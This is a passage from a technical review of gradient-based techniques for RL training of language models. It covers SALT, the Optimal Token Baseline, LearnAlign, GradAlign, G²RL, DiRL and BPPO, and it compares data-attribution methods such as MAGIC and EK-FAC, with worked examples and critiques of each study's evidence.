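Chang and colleagues varied the group size from 2 to 256 and found that neither measure grew in proportion to it. In another comparison, which fixed the total number of responses, larger groups had a higher participation ratio but a lower effective sample size. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an effective sample size of 0.31 with GRPO and 0.82 with DAPO, a variant that skips prompts whose responses all receive the same reward.

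The value of 0.31 is good evidence of cancellation, because unrelated gradients would give about 1. The fact that the effective sample size doesn't grow in proportion to the number of responses is weaker evidence. Such growth would require many of the terms to point in similar directions, which we shouldn't expect from noisy samples.

A further test is also hard to interpret, because independent responses would produce the same pattern that Chang and colleagues take as support for their explanation. They found that as groups grew, the share of the gradients' squared length outside the group average rose and then levelled off, while the update became shorter. For independent responses in groups of size G, the expected share is about 1 − 1/G, which is 50 per cent for groups of 2, 88 per cent for groups of 8 and over 99 per cent for groups of 256. Averaging more responses also shortens the random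 part of the update.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report a similar concentration of gradients. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. The gradients covered only about two directions at each group size, by a measure similar to the participation ratio, but the model still learned faster with larger groups. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the better estimate that additional responses give of the direction in which to move. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of whether larger groups are worthwhile.

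### SALT changes the advantages

SALT, the method of Chang and colleagues, keeps the sampled responses and their rewards but gives them new advantages. It puts the advantages of all responses in the batch into a vector a, and finds the dominant directions from the dot products between the responses' output-layer gradients. The new advantages are:

a′ = P a + α (I − P) a₊

P projects onto the dominant directions, and a₊ is a with every negative advantage set to zero. The factor α is 1 minus the effective sample size, or zero if that difference is negative. The second term is therefore largest when cancellation is strongest, and it uses only the better-than-average responses.

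Suppose one correct and one wrong response both have the gradient (3, 0, 0), another correct response has (0, 1, 0), and another wrong one has (0, 0, 1). The original advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The participation ratio is 1.2, so SALT treats only the direction shared by the first two responses as dominant. The effective sample size is 0.1, so α is 0.9.

| Response | Gradient | GRPO advantage | SALT advantage |
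|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1 | (3, 0, 0) | +1 | +0.45 |
| Wrong 1 | (3, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.45 |
| Correct 2 | (0, 1, 0) | +1 | +0.90 |
| Wrong 2 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The first two responses still cancel, but with less weight. The unusual correct response keeps most of its advantage, and the unusual wrong one no longer affects the update. Without the factor 1/G, the update changes from (0, 1, −1) to (0, 0.9, 0). In other cases SALT changes very little. For the four responses in the earlier table, it multiplies every advantage by 0.47, which shortens the update without changing its direction.

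SALT deliberately departs from GRPO's gradient estimate. Chang and colleagues call it a biased substitute and don't claim that it follows the true gradient of the expected reward or that training will always improve. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference between SALT's update and GRPO's was 16 per cent of the length of GRPO's update. The effective sample size rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

The main experiments trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per prompt, and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. Averaged over five runs, SALT raised accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points and lengthened training by 7.7 per cent. With GRPO on one of the two training sets, average accuracy rose from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 66.9 to 69.7 per cent for the larger one.

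The gains were also larger on tasks with more cancellation. On a scale where higher values mean stronger cancellation, the programming benchmark HumanEval had a value of 0.21 and a gain of 1.3 points. Two sets of logic puzzles had values of 0.52 and 0.55 and gains of 3.4 and 3.7 points.

Replacing the dominant directions with random ones removed the improvement. On the smaller model, average accuracy was 51.2 per cent, the same as for GRPO alone. The output-layer gradients therefore contain information useful for setting advantages. This doesn't show that they approximate the full gradients well, because no run used full gradients or simple text similarity to find the dominant directions. The higher effective sample size isn't independent evidence either, since Chang and colleagues calculated it from the same dot products that SALT uses to set the advantages. The evidence for the proxy's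 accuracy is still the comparison with full gradients in the section on choosing layers.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

The Optimal Token Baseline of Li and colleagues changes the baseline instead of the finished advantages. GRPO subtracts the plain average of the group's rewards, so every response has the same influence on the baseline. But responses with long gradients add more noise to the update than responses with short ones. If W is a response's squared gradient length and R its reward, the method chooses the baseline B that minimises the average of W × (R − B)². Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average:

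B = sum of W × R / sum of W

At each token position, W is the sum of the squared residual norms of the response's tokens up to that point. This is the forward-pass proxy for gradient length from the section on the last layer, so W mostly reflects how many uncertain tokens the response contains and how uncertain they are.

Suppose one of four responses is correct and has W = 30 at some position, while the three wrong ones have W = 10. GRPO's baseline is 0.25, but the weighted baseline is 30/60 = 0.5. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, using the weighted baseline changes the correct response's advantage from 0.75 to 0.5 and each wrong response's advantage from −0.25 to −0.5. The sum of W × (R − B)² falls from 18.75 to 15.

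At a later position, the correct response might have W = 40 and the wrong ones W = 120 each. The baseline would then be 0.1 and the correct response's advantage 0.9. Tokens in the same response can therefore have different advantages, even though the response has only one reward.

The advantages also no longer add up to zero. With a baseline of 0.5, they are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to −1. So a component shared by all the gradients doesn't cancel as it does under GRPO. The method trades this cancellation for less noise overall.

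Li and colleagues tested the baseline on mathematics problems, with and without letting the model run Python code. The table gives each method's best score during training. SimpleTIR is a method for stabilising training with tools.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
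| Qwen2.5-7B with tools, GRPO | 18.5 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools, SimpleTIR | 26.7 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools, Optimal Token Baseline | 28.1 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 84.7 |

Much of the new baseline's advantage comes from stability. In the runs with tools, training with it stayed stable, while every other method except SimpleTIR collapsed within about 100 steps.

Li and colleagues also report that groups of 4 performed about as well as groups of 32, while using 66 per cent fewer tokens without tools and 68 per cent fewer with them. Both group sizes used the new baseline, so the reduction isn't relative to GRPO. Going from 32 responses to 4 should cut the tokens in each step by 87.5 per cent if the responses are equally long, so the smaller groups probably needed more steps.

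These results show that the weighted baseline improves training, but they don't show that the residual norm accurately measures the length of the full gradient. Li and colleagues show that the weighted baseline reduces gradient variance, but they use the residual norm to estimate that variance. The length of the combined gradient does provide independent evidence of stable training, because it stayed steady with the weighted baseline but spiked suddenly with other methods.

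When Li and colleagues used response length as the weight instead of the residual norm, training collapsed early. The residual norm is therefore the better weight, but it could work well only because it identifies uncertain tokens. To test its accuracy as a proxy, one could compute exact gradients for a sample of tokens on a small model, then compare the baseline they produce with the one the residual norm produces.

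### LearnAlign chooses representative prompts

Gradients can also help to decide which prompts the model should train on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, select prompts from a training set without using a separate target task. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a random subset of the prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt and calculate the success rate p.
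3. Compute a gradient for each prompt, compress it with a random projection and scale it to length 1.
4. Multiply this vector by p(1 − p), compute its dot products with the vectors of all the prompts and select the prompts with the highest average.

The average dot product with all the vectors equals the dot product with their average, so LearnAlign scores prompts higher when they push the model in the most common direction. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the formula for the group update, is 0.25 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.09 for one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. LearnAlign thus restores one influence on a gradient's length while leaving out the tendency of short responses to have long gradients.

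On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 55.7 per cent before reinforcement learning and 77.0 per cent after training on the full dataset. It scored 77.5 per cent after training on 1,000 selected prompts and 75.6 per cent after training on 1,000 random ones. The test set has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the differences between the three trained models are small.

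The gains were clearer when Li and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from a harder set of about 17,000. The table shows average scores over four mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model | Random 1,000 | LearnAlign 1,000 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 42.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 54.6 | 58.9 |

For the smaller model, selection and training took 11.3 GPU-hours in total, compared with 42.3 for training on all the data. To save time, Li and colleagues computed the gradient of only one correct response per prompt. This gradient includes the shared component that would cancel in GRPO's update, so it can differ considerably from the prompt's real effect. Using all the responses raised the average score from 42.4 to 43.3 but increased selection time from 8.9 to 22.8 hours.

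The success rate seems to matter at least as much as the gradients. Without the factor p(1 − p), the 1,000 prompts selected from GSM8K gave 75.6 per cent, the same as random selection. Replacing gradient similarity with text-feature similarity gave 75.7 per cent. For the 3-billion-parameter model, text features came within 0.2 points of gradients on GSM8K, but gradients were 2.6 points better on MATH500.

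### GradAlign aims at a target

LearnAlign can't measure whether the most common direction in the training data is useful. GradAlign, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a small set of trusted problems as the target. It samples responses to these problems, computes a group gradient for each problem and averages the gradients. It then ranks the candidate prompts by the cosine between their group gradients and this average, and trains on the highest-ranked ones. It repeats the selection every ten steps with new responses. The gradients cover all the parameters. They also include the advantages, so the component shared within each group has already cancelled.

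Yang and colleagues tested GradAlign on three kinds of imperfect training data. In the first, half the problems received random rewards. In the second, only 12 per cent of the problems belonged to the target task, the number puzzle Countdown. The third was a large collection of problems from the web, many too simple to be useful. The table compares GradAlign with LearnAlign, random selection and a rule that picks the prompts with success rates closest to 50 per cent. Changes in the selected data are measured from the start of training to step 100 for the random rewards and to step 50 for Countdown.

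| Method | Random-reward problems selected | Accuracy, random rewards | Countdown problems selected | Accuracy, Countdown | Accuracy, web data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50% | 37.2 | 12% | 10.4 | 45.0 |
| Success rate near 50% | 82% → 87% | 15.2 | 8% → 2% | 15.2 | 44.3 |
| LearnAlign | 34% → 48% | 39.1 | 47% → 61% | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| GradAlign | 18% → 30% | 44.4 | 93% → 62% | 34.0 | 47.1 |

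The random rewards show why success rates aren't enough to select prompts. If a coin toss decides the reward, the success rate is about 50 per cent, which makes the prompt look ideal, but the advantages are unrelated to the quality of the responses. The prompt's gradient therefore has an expected dot product of zero with the target gradient, so GradAlign can often filter the prompt out.

The share of random-reward problems is more direct evidence than the trained model's accuracy, because Yang and colleagues knew which problems they had corrupted. The share confirms that gradient alignment distinguishes useful prompts from useless ones, at least when the difference is this large. GradAlign doesn't use last-layer proxies, so this result isn't evidence for them. The comparison with LearnAlign is somewhat unequal, since only GradAlign had access to target problems.

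There don't have to be many of those problems. Accuracy on Countdown was 32.7 per cent with 10 of them and 34.0 per cent with 100. In a mathematics experiment, training directly on the target problems improved results on those problems but generalised less well to the test sets. Training with the scoring takes about 65 per cent more computation than ordinary training.

The scores of individual prompts are very noisy. When Yang and colleagues computed them twice with different sampled responses, the correlation between the two sets was 0.30 with 32 responses per prompt, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Most of the main experiments used only 16. Selection can still work because the errors partly average out over a thousand or more selected prompts, but a single score from 16 responses is a poor guide to how that prompt will change the model.

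## Can gradient features find sampled responses that teach something new?

GRPO gives every correct response to a prompt the same advantage, whether its solution is common or rare. G²RL, a method from Liang and colleagues, increases the reward of correct responses whose gradient features differ from those of the rest of the group. The idea is that such responses would change the model in ways the others don't, even if their text is similar.

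### How G²RL scores novelty

Each response's feature is the average of its tokens' sensitivity features. A correct response starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of −1. The method then has five steps:

1. Scale each response's feature to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compute the cosine between every pair of responses in the group.
3. For each response, give its peers weights that add up to one and are proportional to e^reward. A correct peer counts about 7.4 times as much as a wrong one.
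4. Compute the novelty score: √(1 − sum of weight × cosine²).
5. Stretch the scores so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Multiply each reward by 1 + λ × stretched score, and cap the result at 3 in either direction.

GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards. Liang and colleagues give the stretching in the last step as an example of a suitable transformation, and λ sets the strength of the effect.

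The table shows the calculation for a group of three responses with λ = 1. For the first response, the other correct response has a weight of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.8, while the wrong one has a cosine of 0. The weighted sum of squared cosines is 0.88 × 0.8² = 0.56, so the novelty score is √(1 − 0.56) = 0.66.

| Response | Direction | Weighted squared cosines | Novelty score | New reward | GRPO advantage | New advantage |
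|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1 | (1, 0) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Correct 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | (0, 1) | 0.18 | 0.91 | −2.00 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

The wrong response's penalty doubles, but its advantage hardly changes, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows too. Liang and colleagues also say that a wrong response similar to the correct ones gets a milder penalty. This can only be true relative to other wrong responses in its group, because their formula multiplies the reward of −1 by a factor of at least 1 and so never reduces the penalty itself.

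The effect is much larger if all three responses are correct. Plain GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. With the same directions as before, G²RL gives them advantages of 0.15, −1.29 and 1.14, so the second response becomes less likely even though it is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation turns differences in novelty into full-size advantages, however small λ is. *ExTra* (2026), which measures novelty with text embeddings, avoids this problem by adding its bonus after normalisation.

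Liang and colleagues describe the score as the part of a response's direction that its peers can't explain, but the formula only averages the squared cosines. In the example, the direction of Correct 2 is exactly 0.8 times that of Correct 1 plus 0.6 times that of the wrong response. Its peers explain it completely, so by that description its novelty score should be 0, but the formula gives 0.63.

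Squaring also removes the sign of the cosine. If Correct 2 pointed in the direction (−0.8, −0.6) instead, every other number in the table would stay the same. A correct response with direction (−1, 0) would count as a copy of Correct 1, because the squared cosine is 1 in both cases. The score is therefore highest for perpendicular directions and as low for opposite directions as for identical ones. But to the extent that the feature represents the update, two copies with equal advantages move the model twice as far as one, while two opposite responses of equal strength cancel.

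### Results on mathematics problems

Liang and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling 16 responses per prompt. They compared G²RL with plain GRPO and two other ways to encourage variety. An entropy bonus rewards randomness in the model's output, and EVOL-RL rewards responses that a separate embedding model places far from the others in meaning. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in per cent.

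| Model and method | MATH500 | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 63.5 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.7B, entropy bonus | 64.3 | 32.2 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.7B, EVOL-RL | 64.3 | 32.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.7B, G²RL | 66.2 | 33.9 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 76.9 | 47.9 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| 4B, entropy bonus | 79.0 | 50.5 | 17.8 | 16.1 |
| 4B, EVOL-RL | 80.0 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| 4B, G²RL | 80.8 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 20.1 |

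G²RL has the highest score in every column, but for the 4B model, the other two methods also achieve most of its gain over GRPO. Its largest lead over the better of the two is 2.6 points, on AIME25. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to less than one additional problem solved per attempt. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

A method that finds new solutions should also raise the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. On AIME25, this chance for the 4B model was 45.0 per cent with G²RL, 41.5 with the entropy bonus and 32.5 with GRPO. On MATH500, the three scores were 93.6, 93.2 and 90.8. G²RL also beat EVOL-RL by 58.5 per cent to 57.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions that extends beyond mathematics.

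### Did the gradients spread out?

To test whether G²RL makes responses more varied, Liang and colleagues sampled 8 responses from the trained models to each of 30 AIME25 problems. They compared every pair of responses to the same problem by the cosine of their gradient features and by their similarity in meaning according to an embedding model.

| Measure | GRPO | G²RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of gradient features | 0.208 | 0.064 |
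| Pairs with a negative cosine | 5.91% | 28.09% |
| Mean similarity of meaning | 0.738 | 0.769 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that G²RL leads the model to explore structurally different solutions, and that embeddings are a poor guide to this kind of variety. But they measure variety with the same feature that the training rewards, so a lower cosine shows that the model responded to the reward, not that the full gradients spread out. Responses with different summed features can have similar gradients, and vice versa. Computing full gradients for a few hundred of these responses would test this directly.

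The paper also emphasises the nearly fivefold increase in negative pairs, although the score doesn't favour negative cosines. The lower average alone may explain the increase. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, the GRPO figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.13. Shifting that distribution down to a mean of 0.064 would make 32 per cent of the pairs negative, slightly more than the study found.

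The features weren't very similar to begin with. A cosine of 0.208 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, and a response with that cosine to all its peers would have a novelty score of 0.98. If most scores in a group are this close to 1, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 greatly magnifies small differences, some of which may be noise.

### DiRL separates reasoning from memorisation

Xia and colleagues developed DiRL because they object that G²RL rewards responses that push the model in a new direction, whether those responses contain different reasoning or vary a memorised pattern. Zhenwen Liang and Kishan Panaganti worked on both methods.

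DiRL first computes a direction in the hidden states meant to separate reasoning from recall. Xia and colleagues collected prompts that require reasoning, such as school mathematics, and prompts that require recall, such as factual questions. They took the final hidden state at the end of each prompt, averaged it over each set and subtracted the recall average from the reasoning average. The resulting vector, k, stays the same throughout training.

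DiRL uses k in three places. First, k sets the token weights from the section on the last layer. Each weight is the sigmoid (a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1) of the dot product between the token's hidden state and k. Second, DiRL uses k and the average hidden state of each response to assign the response to a reasoning group or a memorisation group. Finally, it computes all novelty scores relative to the reasoning group, then adds a novelty bonus to responses in that group and subtracts a novelty bonus from responses in the memorisation group.

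Xia and colleagues report the best results with a bonus strength of 1.5, which is large enough to outweigh correctness. The most novel response in the reasoning group gets a reward of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 even if it is wrong, while the memorisation response furthest from the reasoning group gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 even if it is correct.

All of this therefore depends on whether k separates reasoning from memorisation. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject, with more mathematics in the reasoning set and more general knowledge in the recall set. Xia and colleagues reduced this problem by including mathematics problems in both sets, after GPT-4o had rated how much reasoning each one required. Even so, recalling a fact isn't the same as reproducing a memorised solution, and the prompts include no direct examples of memorised solutions.

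Xia and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models on the same 7,500 problems and reran G²RL and the other baselines. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for the 4B model.

| Test | GRPO, Liang and colleagues | GRPO, rerun | G²RL, Liang and colleagues | G²RL, rerun | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| AMC | 47.9 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| AIME24 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 19.9 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
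| AIME25 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 18.3 |

DiRL had the best scores in its own paper's comparison, but on both AIME tests it scored below the original G²RL result. In the DiRL paper's rerun, G²RL's advantage over GRPO fell from 10.1 points to 5.2 on AIME25 and from 4.4 to 1.1 on AMC. The two papers share authors and list nearly identical training settings, so these differences suggest how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to the method.

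With the 4B model, 45.8 per cent of responses fell in the reasoning group under G²RL and 60.0 per cent under DiRL. This comparison has the same weakness as G²RL's geometry study, because DiRL rewards responses for belonging to that group. GSM-Symbolic, which changes the details of school mathematics problems so that memorised solutions no longer fit, gives more independent evidence. The 4B model scored 93 per cent with DiRL, 85 with EVOL-RL and 80 with G²RL. On the version with the strongest changes, the scores were 82, 78 and 76, in the same order. These results fit the claim that DiRL improves reasoning, but a model that is simply better at mathematics would also score higher.

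### An outside rerun, and a method that rewards similarity

Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) also tested G²RL in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and averaged each result over 10 runs. G²RL had higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on four competition benchmarks, but the gains were at most 0.54 points, and the standard deviation between runs was mostly around 1 point.

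This rerun may not match the original method. Zheng and colleagues report that G²RL made training steps 37 per cent slower because it requires backpropagation through several layers, but the version Liang and colleagues describe needs only the forward pass.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, GAR, does nearly the opposite of G²RL. It computes a feature for each response by multiplying each token's sensitivity feature by its hidden state, entry by entry, and averaging over the response. It then rewards correct responses whose feature has a high cosine similarity to that of an expert's solution. On the 4B model, GAR scored 8.5 per cent on the AIME problems from 2026, compared with 7.3 for G²RL and 6.8 for GRPO, and it beat G²RL in all eight single-attempt comparisons. Only GAR used the expert solutions, so the methods weren't compared on equal terms. Still, the results suggest that similarity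 to a good solution can be a better signal than difference from the group.

### Correct and wrong responses to the same prompt

In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured similarity between responses using their gradients instead of last-layer features. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and kept only the largest 10 to 100,000 entries of each gradient. They divided the average cosine similarity for each type of pair by the average for responses to different prompts.

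Two correct or two wrong responses to the same prompt had much more similar gradients than responses to different prompts did. For one correct and one wrong response, the ratio of their similarity to that of responses to different prompts was low and negative. This pattern held at three sampling temperatures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that two correct or two wrong responses largely repeat each other, while a correct and a wrong response provide a useful contrast.

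However, they don't say whether their gradients include the advantage, and including it could explain the negative values. Correct and wrong responses have advantages of opposite signs, so multiplying each gradient by its response's advantage reverses the sign of the cosine between a correct response's gradient and a wrong one's. In the previous section's example of four responses, all the log-probability gradients have positive cosines with each other, but after this multiplication the cosine is negative for every pair of a correct and a wrong response. The measurement would then show only that the two classes have opposite advantages. Cosines between the log-probability gradients would show whether the negative values come from the advantages.

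Position in the text can also affect how similar correct responses look. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared final hidden states, not gradients, for 10 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Just before the final answer, correct responses were more similar to each other than to wrong ones. Within the answer, the cosine similarities between correct responses were close to 1 because they contained the same answer. A gradient summed over the whole response mixes both kinds of similarity.

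Zhao and colleagues use their finding to speed up training with BPPO, which keeps only the shortest correct and the shortest wrong response from each group and updates the model on roughly the first half of each. On GSM8K, with 16 responses per prompt, BPPO trained 5.9 times as fast as GRPO and reached 75.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for GRPO. Updating on one correct and one wrong response chosen at random also worked, reaching 76.8 per cent accuracy in a separate comparison.

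This success doesn't require the gradients within a class to be nearly identical. The direction of GRPO's update is the average gradient of the correct responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones. A single random pair gives a noisier estimate of that direction, but BPPO can average out some of the noise by using more prompts in each batch.

### Token overlap predicts gradient similarity

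*Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) most clearly challenges the idea that gradients reveal something the text doesn't. It compares the cosine similarity between two responses' gradients with the responses' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct token sequences that occur in both divided by the number that occur in at least one. With single words as tokens, "the sum is 12" and "the sum is 15" share three of their five distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6.

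One experiment used 2,048 responses to 256 questions from each of two sets of geometry problems, sampled during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. It compared only responses to the same question that had the same advantage, so opposite advantages can't have produced the results. In both datasets, responses with more tokens in common tended to have more similar gradients, and the correlation was strong.

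Some of the correlation may come from differences between questions. If one question leads to short, formulaic answers and another to long, varied ones, pairs of answers to the first will have both more overlap and more similar gradients. A novelty score needs to identify which of several responses to the same question is unusual. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would show whether overlap predicts this.

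Yang and colleagues use the overlap to remove redundant responses before the update. Among responses to the same question with the same advantage, they drop any whose Jaccard similarity to one already kept is above 0.2. On one dataset, average accuracy was 51.3 per cent with plain GRPO, 52.1 with one random response kept for each advantage value, and 52.6 with the overlap rule. Most of the gain therefore came from grouping by advantage, and the remaining 0.5 points are weak evidence that overlap identifies the responses worth keeping.

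G²RL's feature is likely to follow a response's wording because of how it is computed. The feature is the average token residual multiplied by Wᵀ, where W is the output layer. For each vocabulary token, the average residual is the token's share of the response's tokens minus the average probability the model gave it. If "therefore" makes up 5 per cent of the tokens and the model gave it an average probability of 3 per cent, its entry is 0.02. Token order affects the feature only through the probabilities, so the feature measures which words the response used more or less often than the model predicted.

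This is still more than plain overlap, because tokens that the model predicted with near certainty cancel out and words with similar rows in W count as similar. Chang and colleagues also argue that responses can differ as text and still have largely redundant gradients. But the geometry study doesn't show how much the feature adds beyond plain overlap, because it compares the feature with an embedding of the response's meaning. An embedding model can give two solutions a high similarity because they are about the same problem, even if they share few phrases. The disagreement that Liang and colleagues found could therefore be between meaning and wording.

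Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that gradient features also reflect how a problem was solved. On six problems that the model solved in clearly different ways, the features of correct responses that used the expert's method had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with those of the expert's solution, compared with 0.13 for correct responses that used other methods. They take this to confirm that the feature captures the derivation and not the surface of the text. However, solutions that use the same method also tend to share terms and formulas, so token overlap might distinguish the methods equally well.

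Neither G²RL nor DiRL was compared with a baseline that measures novelty by token overlap. Adding one would only require replacing the squared cosines in the novelty score with Jaccard similarities. If accuracy stayed the same after this change, the gradient features would just be a more complicated way to measure differences in wording.

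## Do cheap scores agree with influence functions and with retraining?

Gradient products would be enough for most purposes if they ranked training samples the way retraining does. Whether they do depends largely on the kind of retraining, because continuing to train a finished model can produce a different ranking than retraining from scratch.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

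1. Remove a random set of samples, for example 1 per cent of the training data, and retrain the model on the rest. Repeat this with many different sets.
2. Measure each retrained model's loss on a target.
3. Use the method to predict the same losses. Most methods do this by adding up the scores of the removed samples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the measured losses, and average it over many targets.

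Suppose a method predicts that removing sample A would raise the target's loss by 0.05, B by 0.02 and C by 0.01, while removing D would lower it by 0.01. Four retrained models, each without two of the samples, then give these results:

| Removed samples | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2 | 1 |
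| B and C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.00 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |

The method swapped the top two sets, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The LDS would still be 0.8 if every prediction were a thousand times larger, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

Leaving out one sample at a time would be a more direct test, but the effect of one sample is usually tiny compared with the chance differences between training runs. Suppose the target's loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.02, and leaving out a sample changes it by 0.001. The difference between one run with the sample and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.028, or 28 times the effect. We would need 3,200 runs with the sample and 3,200 without it to reduce the standard error of the average difference to half the effect.

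Removing many samples at once produces a larger effect than removing one. The experimenter can also fix the starting parameters and the data order so that the runs differ only in their data. Sindlinger and colleagues mention that leaving out single samples can also miss the effect of a group, such as a set of near-duplicates.

### MAGIC differentiates through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, fixes the randomness in training and gives every sample a weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the sample. With the randomness fixed, the finished model's loss on a target is a function of these weights, and MAGIC computes its exact derivative with respect to each one.

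MAGIC works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it calculates how a change in the weights would have altered the update, and how that would have affected the finished model. This requires the model and optimizer states from every step. Storing them all would take too much memory, so MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the rest.

MAGIC is still a first-order method, because it estimates the effect of removing a sample by extrapolating linearly from a tiny reduction in the sample's weight. But unlike a product of two gradients, its derivative accounts for the optimizer and for all the training that happens after the sample is used.

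Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, two methods that approximate the curvature of the loss. When they removed 1 per cent of a small image classifier's training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 and the best existing method had 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent, because the first-order estimate becomes less accurate further from the original data.

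The results suggest that the effects of removing a few samples add up almost exactly when the randomness is fixed, so the other methods must score low for other reasons. One is how they approximate the derivative. Another is that TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the order of the data, so they can't predict effects that depend on the order in one run. The comparison didn't include a plain gradient product.

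MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each target, and each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single target in the image experiment, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC. However, their computation hardly grows with the number of targets, while MAGIC would need the equivalent of 150 to 250 training runs for 50 targets.

Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a sample's weight doesn't change the result erratically. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training the model for a few hundred steps beforehand is often enough to fix this, but the method then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. MAGIC is therefore most useful for a small number of important targets, or for checking cheaper methods on models small enough to retrain.

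### How EK-FAC and DataInf approximate the curvature

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the approximations EK-FAC uses to make the inverse Hessian in the influence function manageable. EK-FAC leaves out the part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the model's outputs, and it ignores interactions between layers. Within a linear layer, it then assumes that the inputs a and the error signals e are uncorrelated, so it can replace the layer's curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices, the averages of a aᵀ and e eᵀ.

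For the layer of Qwen2.5-7B with 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 4.6 × 10¹⁵ entries. The two smaller matrices have 372 million entries in total, and inverting them separately gives the inverse for the whole layer.

A layer with a single weight shows the error this can cause. Suppose the input and error signal are both 1 for one sample and both 3 for another. The gradients are 1 and 9, so the average squared gradient, which represents the curvature here, is 41. The average squared input and the average squared error signal are both 5, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 25. The estimate is too low because large inputs and large error signals occur together.

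This version is called K-FAC. EK-FAC adds a correction, the "E" in its name, which measures the actual average squared gradient along each direction that the two matrices identify. This requires another pass over the training data. With only one weight there is only one direction, so the correction restores the exact value of 41.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Previously, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In the paper's tests, EK-FAC was competitive with iterative methods that take much more computation.

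DataInf is simpler. It also treats each layer separately, and it uses the average outer product of the training gradients with themselves as the curvature. Inverting this average is difficult, but the inverse for a single sample has a short formula. DataInf therefore inverts the matrix for each sample first and averages the results afterwards:

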